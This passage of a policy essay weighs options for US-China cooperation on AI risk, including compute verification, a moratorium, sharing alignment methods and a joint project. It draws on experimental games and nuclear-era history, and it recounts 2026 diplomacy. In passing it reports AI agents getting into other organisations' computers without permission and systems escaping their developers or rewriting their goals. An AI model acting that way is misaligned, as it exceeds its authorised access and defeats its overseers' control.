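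Companies would also share their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system. Each state could destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own as a result.

The plan would erase almost all of the leader's advantage. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason for China to agree, since it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. Washington would give up about as much as it would in exchange for half of a joint project, but it would keep its own companies and wouldn't have to wait until 2040 for the benefits. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that growth would remain extraordinary and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

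The AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the chips they missed. Koopmanschap and Barten's less optimistic estimate leaves perhaps a million chips untraced, about 5% of the world's stock. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

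A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario as giving a secret project less than a 10% chance of success, but objects that China would gain by cheating anyway because the deal slows America down. The slowdown is a reason for China to sign the deal rather than break it. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 0.5 to China and a successful secret project is worth 1, while discovery restarts a race between equals, worth −0.41 at T = 6. With a 10% chance of success, cheating is a mistake if the chance of discovery is above about 5.5%.

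*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more serious problem. It says Plan A has detailed arrangements for making computing power visible and for mutual destruction, but no procedure for making joint decisions. If one government thinks a new system is safe and the other doesn't, it isn't clear who decides whether the ceiling rises. A joint project would have to settle this in its founding treaty, as MacAskill's draft does with voting shares. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that in Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but officials explain away the warnings. Pooling wouldn't prevent that, because officials on a joint board could do the same.

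### A moratorium

The MIRI researchers think that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits depend on how many FLOP go into training a system:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
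| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The MIRI draft's upper limit is very strict. MacAskill's proposed limit for work outside a joint project is a thousand times higher. DeepSeek's R1, a model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

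The agreement also bans research into better general training methods. The MIRI researchers say the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years, a training run at their limit could achieve what takes 10^27 FLOP today. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make violations easier to detect.

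The coalition would verify the limits on training by locating existing chips, tracking new ones, and giving inspectors continuous physical access to large data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden sites, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container, would take less than ten months, and 1,000 would take about a month.

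Inspectors would therefore miss some violations of a limit this low. That may be tolerable, because a single run slightly above the limit would only produce a model like those of 2025. A violator would have to exceed the limit by much more to become dangerous, and setting it low gives inspectors a chance to catch the violator first. If they did, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means.

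The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead and many benefits of stronger AI, risks exposing secrets to inspectors, and creates powers that governments could abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. But while the halt holds, the risk from new superintelligent systems is close to zero, and no joint project can make it that low. Roussel and colleagues' result that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest applies most clearly to a leader that thinks alignment is very hard.

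However, a halt has to last. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years but only a 21% chance of surviving thirty. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two. Its timetable depends on very capable AI systems solving alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. The MIRI researchers reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may be misaligned. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether AI can do this research safely, because a long halt would waste time if it can and Plan A would stop too late if it can't.

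Pooling might also follow a moratorium. The MIRI draft lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of proven success in alignment research and a globally monitored development project. A leader that now prefers a halt could therefore want a joint project later, once T has fallen.

### Sharing alignment methods only

Of the cooperative options, the leader gives up the least by sharing its alignment methods and keeping its capabilities private. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that states publish these methods, including code, training procedures and tests. It argues that a method that only keeps an AI under control doesn't help a rival build a stronger one, so the leader reduces everyone's risk and keeps its lead.

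Many alignment methods also increase capability and are therefore difficult to share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, which makes it better behaved but also much more useful. The post concedes this, but lists benchmarks, monitoring systems, the results of attempts to make models misbehave, and tools for seeing what happens inside them as work that adds little capability. For methods that add more, a state could remove the most revealing details before sharing them, or accept a small loss of advantage. The post proposes that an independent authority decide what counts as an alignment method, with international inspections modelled on those for nuclear energy.

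Sharing a safety method with a rival reduces the overall risk less when the leader is strong. Suppose the leader has a method that makes each month of safety work 50% more productive. At T = 6, with three months available, the method cuts the leader's own risk from 61% to 47%. If the leader keeps it secret, the rival's risk stays at 61%. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe and the leader wins 80% of the time, the overall risk is then 50%. Sharing the method would lower that by only three more percentage points, to 47%.

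Even so, the leader should usually share. If D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1, sharing is worthwhile unless it lowers the leader's chance of winning by more than about five percentage points. If D is 9, that threshold rises to 46 points. Sharing most tests and monitoring tools would surely lower the leader's chance by less than that.

If both states respond to the better method by cutting their safety work from three months to two, the risk returns to 61%. Exchanging methods doesn't prevent them from doing this, and both have a reason to do it because each still wants to finish first.

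### What pooling adds

The next table compares the courses at T = 6, where an ordinary race carries a 61% risk.

| Course | Risk | What the leader gives up | What it must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a six-month lead | 37% | Its lead | How close the rival is |
| Sharing methods | 47%, if nobody speeds up | A little of its lead | That the rival uses them |
| Pacing, with twelve months for safety | 14% | Most or all of its lead | The rival's unreleased systems |
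| Moratorium | Close to 0 while it holds | Its lead and the benefits of stronger AI | Chips and research worldwide |
| Pooling, with twelve months for safety | 14% | Sole ownership and control | Secret projects and the partner's conduct |

Pacing and pooling carry the same risk if both agreements hold, but they create different temptations. Suppose two equally advanced states have agreed to spend twelve months on safety, and the first to deploy wins everything. With D at 1, each state's payoff from keeping the agreement is 0.30. A state that secretly deploys after eleven months raises the risk only from 14% to 16%, but it is certain to win, so its payoff rises to 0.68. The other state can reason the same way and plan to deploy after ten. If they keep undercutting each other by a month, they stop only at three months, the time this illustration assumes for a race.

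A half share in a joint project is also worth 0.30, but neither partner gains by finishing a month early, because both own the result. Pooling's main advantage over pacing is that it removes the reward for finishing first, whereas pacing keeps that reward and relies on monitoring to stop anyone from pursuing it. A partner could still leave the project and try to win alone, but it would have to break openly with the other or hide an entire laboratory, which is harder than quietly shortening a series of tests.

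Separate projects could also share the prize, but in this example a promise to share would deter the one-month cheat only if it made second place worth at least 89% as much as first. Plan A partly does this by making the permitted systems available to everyone. However, a winner with a decisive advantage could withdraw that access. In a pooled project, a partner with joint control of the system could resist.

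Pooling is therefore worth the extra difficulty only under fairly narrow conditions. Alignment has to be hard enough to need more time than the leader's lead provides, but not so hard that a halt is better. A state must also be able to rush development to completion before inspectors can detect it and its rival can respond. If monitoring were quick and reliable, pacing would give the same safety without a merged laboratory or a shared chain of command.

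The leader doesn't have to choose at once. It would lose little by publishing its tests and monitoring tools now. It can also start counting chips with its rival, since pacing under Plan A, a moratorium and a joint project all depend on knowing where the chips are.

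## How have rivals behaved when a danger was shared?

Pacing, a moratorium and pooling all require rivals to cooperate out of fear of the same disaster. Researchers have tested whether people do this in games played for real money, and the history of the nuclear age shows how governments behaved when far more was at stake.

### Games with a common loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six players a target that nobody could reach alone. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original rules and repeats the game with unequal starting sums. In the original, each player started with €40, and the group had ten rounds to raise €120 for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Players could give €0, €2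 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, they kept whatever they had not given; otherwise, they faced a known chance of losing it.

Ten groups played at each level of risk. An equal share of the target was €20 per player.

| Chance of losing the rest | Expected takings if nobody gives | Takings if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
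| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At 10%, the groups were right not to pay, because the target cost more than the expected loss it prevented. The top row is more worrying, because half the groups missed the target even though paying was worth five times as much as not paying. Most of them missed it narrowly, because players held back in the hope that others would make up the difference.

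These players could lose only the money they had kept, whereas a state could lose far more in a catastrophe than it would give up by being cautious. The bottom row is therefore a misleading comparison for states, even though its risk is similar to the median AI researcher's estimate of 10%.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how players behave when they don't know exactly what danger they face. The experiment put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

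| Chips needed | Loss for each player | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold, but not knowing the size of the loss did no harm. Players who knew the threshold almost always kept their pledges, and the two groups that failed each did so because one person broke a pledge. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets than when it was known, then delivered about half of what they had pledged.

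The difference comes from the prices. If 150 chips are needed and the other nine players have bought 15 each, the last player can spend €6 to avoid losing €15. This is a stag hunt, and people who can talk to each other play it well. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 return, each of those chips is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group. An expensive chip costs €1, so buying one benefits the group but loses the buyer money. If everyone bought all 20 chips, each player would finish with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

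AI safety work looks more like the game with an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how many months of it are enough, and one more month would lower the risk a little but wouldn't determine whether a catastrophe happens. Governments may therefore cooperate even if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, but they may have much more trouble if they can't tell where the danger begins.

Better science would help only if it greatly reduced uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would succeed when this uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it, and their experiments supported the prediction. With the prices in the first experiment, that level is a range of possible thresholds about 16 chips wide. Narrowing the range from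 100 chips to 50 would raise the value of an extra chip to its buyer only from €0.20 to €0.35, still well below its price. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they know that a dangerous threshold exists somewhere than when there isn't one.

Two states have less reason to leave the work to others than the ten students in the experiment did, because each state gets half of the benefit of its own caution, while each student got a tenth. But the Magdeburg students weren't rivals and gained nothing by leaving another player poorer, whereas great powers often think they gain by leaving a rival poorer.

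Barrett and Dannenberg propose rewarding cooperation with a benefit that doesn't depend on where the threshold is. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Once enough others had joined, a country lost more by refusing than it gained. A joint AI project could work the same way if members received chips and products that outsiders did not. A rival could then have good reason to join even if it disagreed with the leader about how much safety work is enough.

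### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government seriously considered giving them up. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report is probably the closest any leading state has come to proposing pooling.

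*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a plan for international control of atomic energy would have worked. The experts who drew it up thought that inspections alone could not stop governments from building bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and have a monopoly on all dangerous work, including research. States could still run power stations with fuel from the authority. Its plants would be spread across several countries so that no member would be left with all of them if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, and keep working on weapons until the authority existed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so it could work only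 with Soviet help.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch described the danger as a common one, telling the delegates on 14 June 1946 that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). But he had changed the plan. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no state able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. His version also returned mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step.

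Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of events a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the start, while the United States gave up little until later and could abandon the process and lose almost nothing. Suppose the rival loses 0.2 from such a survey whatever happens next, and gains 0.5 if the arrangement is completed. It should then agree only if it thinks the leader is more than 40% likely to carry out the rest.

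The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite fault. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called for a ban under which states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. Each country would punish cheating under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Baruch concentrated on the veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power was war. In December, ten members voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

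By then neither government was negotiating in earnest. The Truman administration had given up hope by the middle of the year and kept negotiating for propaganda. Soviet leaders wanted to embarrass the Americans and learn about their bombs. Both countries continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The two governments were in conflict around the world, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies in early 1946 had turned American opinion against sharing anything.

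Washington also misjudged its lead over the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty, and Truman believed in a long monopoly largely because of him. Groves based his confidence partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so people who doubted him could not examine his reasons. Cost was not a great obstacle for the Soviet Union, whose annual output was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, according to one estimate that Zaidi and Dafoe cite.

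In the payoff comparison, a leader that overestimates its chance of winning demands too large a share. Overestimation seems at least as likely with AI, because outsiders can't easily see a competitor's unreleased models. Any officials who did know about those models would have the same advantage over their colleagues that Groves had.

Some officials supported international control for reasons other than fear of the bomb, such as satisfying a worried public and being able to blame Moscow if the talks failed. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his department. He had been a hawk, but came to support cooperation after finding that the bomb gave him no advantage in negotiations with the Soviets. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, first wanted political concessions in return for atomic information, then dropped the demand and argued for an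 agreement just before he retired. Such supporters can help get a radical proposal considered, but they have little reason to defend it when it becomes unpopular.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Forty years later, US President Ronald Reagan offered to share a technology that didn't yet exist. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, partly based in space. According to the Nuclear Museum, Reagan considered it much safer than relying on the threat of mutual destruction. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev feared that it would let the United States strike first and survive the retaliation.

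At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan called reductions in nuclear arms the highest priority, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records. Gorbachev wanted deep cuts too, but he also proposed that both sides keep to the treaty limiting missile defences for ten years and confine any space-based parts of those defences to the laboratory during that time, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Reagan would not accept the restriction. He promised instead to share missile-defence technology once it was available, so that both countries could get rid of their ballistic missiles, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination Reykjavik summit october 1986*.

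Gorbachev replied, "I don’t believe you’re going to share it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot*. He reportedly pointed out that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. The talks ended without an agreement.

Reagan may well have meant his offer to share the shield, but his sincerity could not guarantee what a later government would do once it had the advantage. If a working shield were worth 1 to the United States unshared and 0.6 shared, a future president would have a strong reason to keep it, and Moscow could not force him to share it. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has the same weakness. A Chinese leader could also repeat Gorbachev's remark about dairy equipment, substituting advanced chips.

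A joint project avoids part of this problem because both rivals get the technology as they develop it. Nobody at Reykjavik proposed building the shield together. That would have been hard, since engineers who know how a defence works also know how to defeat it, and each country mainly needed protection from the other. Reagan and Gorbachev shared a fear of nuclear war, but Gorbachev thought the shield would increase the danger to his own country.

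### Helping a rival to avoid accidents

The record is better for technology that prevents accidents and theft. In the early 1960s the United States began to fit some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. American officials then described the idea in public, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy it. This was in America's own interest, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that destroyed both countries.

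After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States went much further, paying Russia and other successor states to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories also worked together to guard nuclear material. Similar contacts with Chinese laboratories began in the 1990s but broke down after a few years, when American politicians accused China of stealing weapon designs. The United States also helped Pakistan with physical security after 2001, but reportedly did not provide the coded locks.

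Jeffrey Ding, who has studied these transfers, argues that their success depends heavily on how complicated the technology is. A government can pass on the idea of a simple lock in a speech, but more complicated systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers pick up by working together for a long time, which requires a fair amount of trust. The Russian case supports him, though Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer a full rival, so it may have accepted help that the Soviet Union would have refused.

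For AI, this suggests further obstacles to sharing alignment methods, besides the fear of making a rival's systems more capable. If engineers must adapt a method to each model, the rival's engineers would have to explain how their own systems work. The recipient may also fear that foreign monitoring software is secretly reporting on its models, just as a state may doubt that a foreign lock would let it fire its own weapons.

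Sharing locks did not slow the arms race, and nobody expected it to. Both sides kept their weapons and built more. Sharing locks is therefore a good precedent for exchanging alignment methods between separate projects, but it offers little evidence about whether states would merge those projects.

### Deliberate attack and accident

An atomic bomb threatens a country mainly when an enemy has it. An American who feared atomic war in 1946 could therefore conclude that the safest course was for the United States to keep its monopoly. Groves told Congress that unless a strict and enforceable agreement outlawed atomic weapons, the United States had to have "the best, the biggest and the most". But a misaligned AI system could ruin the state that built it, so a leading state that fears misalignment can't make itself safe by building more. Premise 1 was much weaker for the bomb than it would be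 for such a system, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is poor evidence about how a leading state would behave if it feared its own AI.

The 1946 case is better evidence about a leading state that trusts its own engineers and fears only its rival's. To that state, the AI race looks much like 1946, because the danger comes from what the other side might build and giving up the lead makes it worse. American and Chinese officials could hold this view privately while agreeing in public that superintelligence threatens everyone. Baruch's speech shows that such public agreement can mean little.

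Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, several of them discouraging for cooperation on AI. By 1946 people knew what a bomb did to a city, whereas the danger of an AI accident can seem theoretical or fantastic. Accidents with bombs are also easier to manage, because bombs do not learn or adapt. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, and governments controlled the whole nuclear industry, while private companies lead in AI. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state is sure it can strike back after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful, so an AI race may not level off in the same way.

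A few differences are more hopeful. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they did in 1946 and had less sharply opposed interests. The first claim is still plausible, but the second depends on what Washington and Beijing want from AI. AI also already has large commercial uses, so a leading state has more to offer a partner than it would have had in 1946, when cheap atomic power was a distant prospect.

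The early nuclear years are a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, and a different president or less tension in Europe might have changed the result. Their account is a more reliable guide to how quickly opinion can change. International control went from a scientists' idea to official American policy within ten months of Hiroshima, and the administration had lost faith in it by about the time Baruch presented it. If an AI accident frightened governments enough to consider pooling, they might have only months to agree on terms, so they would need to work out the staged exchange and the sharing of control beforehand.

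## Do Washington and Beijing act on a shared risk?

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of AI several times and agreed on a few precautions, while continuing to compete. Their conduct is some evidence of how large each thinks the shared risk is, but it is hard to interpret, because a government that feared losing control of AI could have done many of the same things as one that feared only its rival.

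### From Geneva to Mythos

The two governments held their first high-level talks on AI risk in Woodside, California, in 2023. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, seemed serious about setting up an emergency line between the capitals, according to the Los Angeles Times. The next year a large American delegation went to Geneva to follow up. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

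Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. So the Geneva talks don't settle what Beijing believed. Delegates who privately feared runaway AI might still have refused to admit it to a government that was restricting China's supply of chips.

In November 2024, in Peru, Washington and Beijing agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This was a precaution against a shared disaster, but the danger doesn't depend on misalignment, because an obedient system that misread a radar signal could also start a nuclear war.

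Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. That changed in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Before President Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reviving the emergency channel, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to alarm in both capitals over the model. However, a model that can break into banks and government databases is dangerous even if it does exactly what its user wants. A government that feared such a weapon might want an agreement, but it might also want to have the most powerful weapon of this kind itself.

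### The September agreement

In early September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for guardrails and closer communication between the "world's two leading AI powers", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two governments held an AI dialogue that month while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

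Two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the name doesn't show that the dialogue will focus on AI more capable than humans.

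In October, VOA asked specialists what the incident channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into computers in the other country without permission, much as OpenAI's agents had got into Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

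Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital, Beijing could learn within hours that nobody in Washington had ordered it. But the channel would do little about a system that had permanently escaped its developers, and it would not reduce the pressure to finish first.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. His view has some support from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a modest lead makes a forced race more likely than either parity or a wide lead does.

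### Shenzhen and after

In New York on 10 November, Bessent described a slightly more ambitious dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

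On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a rule restricting chip access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

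The meeting took place on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

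The next day Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and did not want AI to act autonomously in major military actions. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, explaining that super intelligence "may be too super", but gave no details. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he had also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. These remarks don't necessarily contradict Trump's rejection of a global regulator, since he can reject one and still make a bargain with a single rival. But his opposition to rules that might slow American companies leaves little that such a bargain could include.

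The military understanding is also thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. They would have to define a major military action and decide how much human involvement is enough. Otherwise, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might meet the standard. Both militaries also want more automation. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies.

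By early December the September agreements had made little visible progress. The status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post. Officials may have met privately, but neither government had announced a result.

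Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation among the expected topics, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). Britain then takes over the G20 presidency. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for an international AI pact at the leaders' summit in Manchester a year later, but he would need American and Chinese consent and will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami.

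The table lists what the two governments have agreed or promised since 2024.

| Arrangement | What each side would give up | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear command and control | One use of AI | Agreed in November 2024 |
| Incident channel | Some secrecy about accidents | Agreed in September, status unclear |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some knowledge of safety testing | Bessent expected it, no result announced |
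| Humans involved in major military decisions | Some speed in war | Spoken understanding only |
| Joint guardrails | Unknown | Announced without details |

None of these would slow either country's most advanced projects, except possibly the guardrails, and none would give either government a share in what the other builds or a veto over its release.

### What the precautions reveal

The incident channel takes so little to run that a government might want it whatever it believed about alignment. In the earlier example, each percentage point of race risk lowers the leader's payoff by 0.018. A channel that cut the risk by a tenth of a point would therefore raise the payoff by 0.0018, whether the leader put the total risk at 1% or 50%. The leader should set up the channel if running it would lower the payoff by less than that.

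Pooling development requires a much stronger belief in the risk than the 2026 agreements do. Even if a joint project carried no risk and the leader valued its half share at 0.5, the leader would prefer to go alone unless it put the race risk above 17%, or above 3% if catastrophe were nine times as bad as winning is good. The agreements are therefore compatible with a wide range of risk estimates, including many too low to justify a joint project.

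Promises by Washington and Beijing to talk about AI may not reflect much fear of it. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and both leaders want to keep relations calm. George Chen, a consultant in Washington, thinks they may prefer to start with easy subjects that produce results (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chen was recommending farm trade and counted AI among the hard subjects, but promising to talk about AI is easy enough. The Taiwanese political scientist Kuo Yu-jen suspects that China's only aim in the three summits of 2026 was to keep talking while nothing changed.

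Even where a government's fear of AI is real, it may be a fear of what the other country will do with it. In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A government with this view may still want a hotline, but it has a reason to speed up its own development, as American officials did when they thought the atomic bomb was dangerous only in foreign hands.

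The strongest Chinese sign of concern about misalignment comes from an adviser who opposes slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But according to The Free Press Journal, he also said that any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Premise 1 is about similar systems. Gao's main disagreement with the American companies calling for a slowdown is over whether the danger justifies holding back the whole field.

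Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the same forum that evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He wanted mandatory incident reporting, and suggested that Washington and Beijing start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident. That would let them cooperate on safety without sharing the technology.

### Why neither government offers more

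A leader could refuse to pool for different reasons. The table applies the payoff formula to three imaginary leaders, using the worked case's figures for the chance of winning and the loss from a catastrophe. The joint project is again free of risk, and if the rival betrays the project, the leader's payoff is −0.5.

| Leader | Race risk | Value of its share | Chance of betrayal | Value of going alone | Value of pooling |
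|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried | 10% | 0.5 | None | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Determined to win | 30% | 0.2 | None | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Distrustful | 30% | 0.5 | 30% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

All three refuse to pool development, so an observer can't infer from a refusal that a government thinks the risk is low. How the government treats its own companies is better evidence. A leading state that feared its own systems but distrusted its rival could still slow down at home if it had a comfortable lead.

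Trump says the United States leads by a lot, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If they believed this and also thought the risk from racing was high, they would have reason to use part of that lead to work on safety. Instead, Trump has resisted binding limits. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This suggests that low estimates of the risk explain American policy better than distrust of China does. The inference is uncertain because politicians often exaggerate a lead in public, and a lead in chips may give only a short lead in frontier AI.

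The value officials place on winning could also explain it. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after Shenzhen. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw a winner-take-all race. Someone who believes this may see little value in half of a joint project. They should still fear a catastrophe before anyone wins, so the belief explains a refusal to share better than a refusal to take precautions.

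China's low estimates of the risk are hard to separate from its distrust of the United States. Sullivan thinks Beijing found talk of misalignment abstract because its own plans for AI had little to do with superintelligence. But China also has reasons to suspect American proposals. A general slowdown would preserve the American lead, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before asking for more cooperation. Washington, for its part, now thinks earlier agreements with China on trade and cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this.

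Xi's calls for cooperation also serve China's interests. In July he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has offered developing countries open-source models and shared computing platforms. Because China is behind, it would gain if the leader shared, but it has less reason to hold back its own industry. This is consistent with Gao's position and with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the developer that is behind keeps racing until it catches up.

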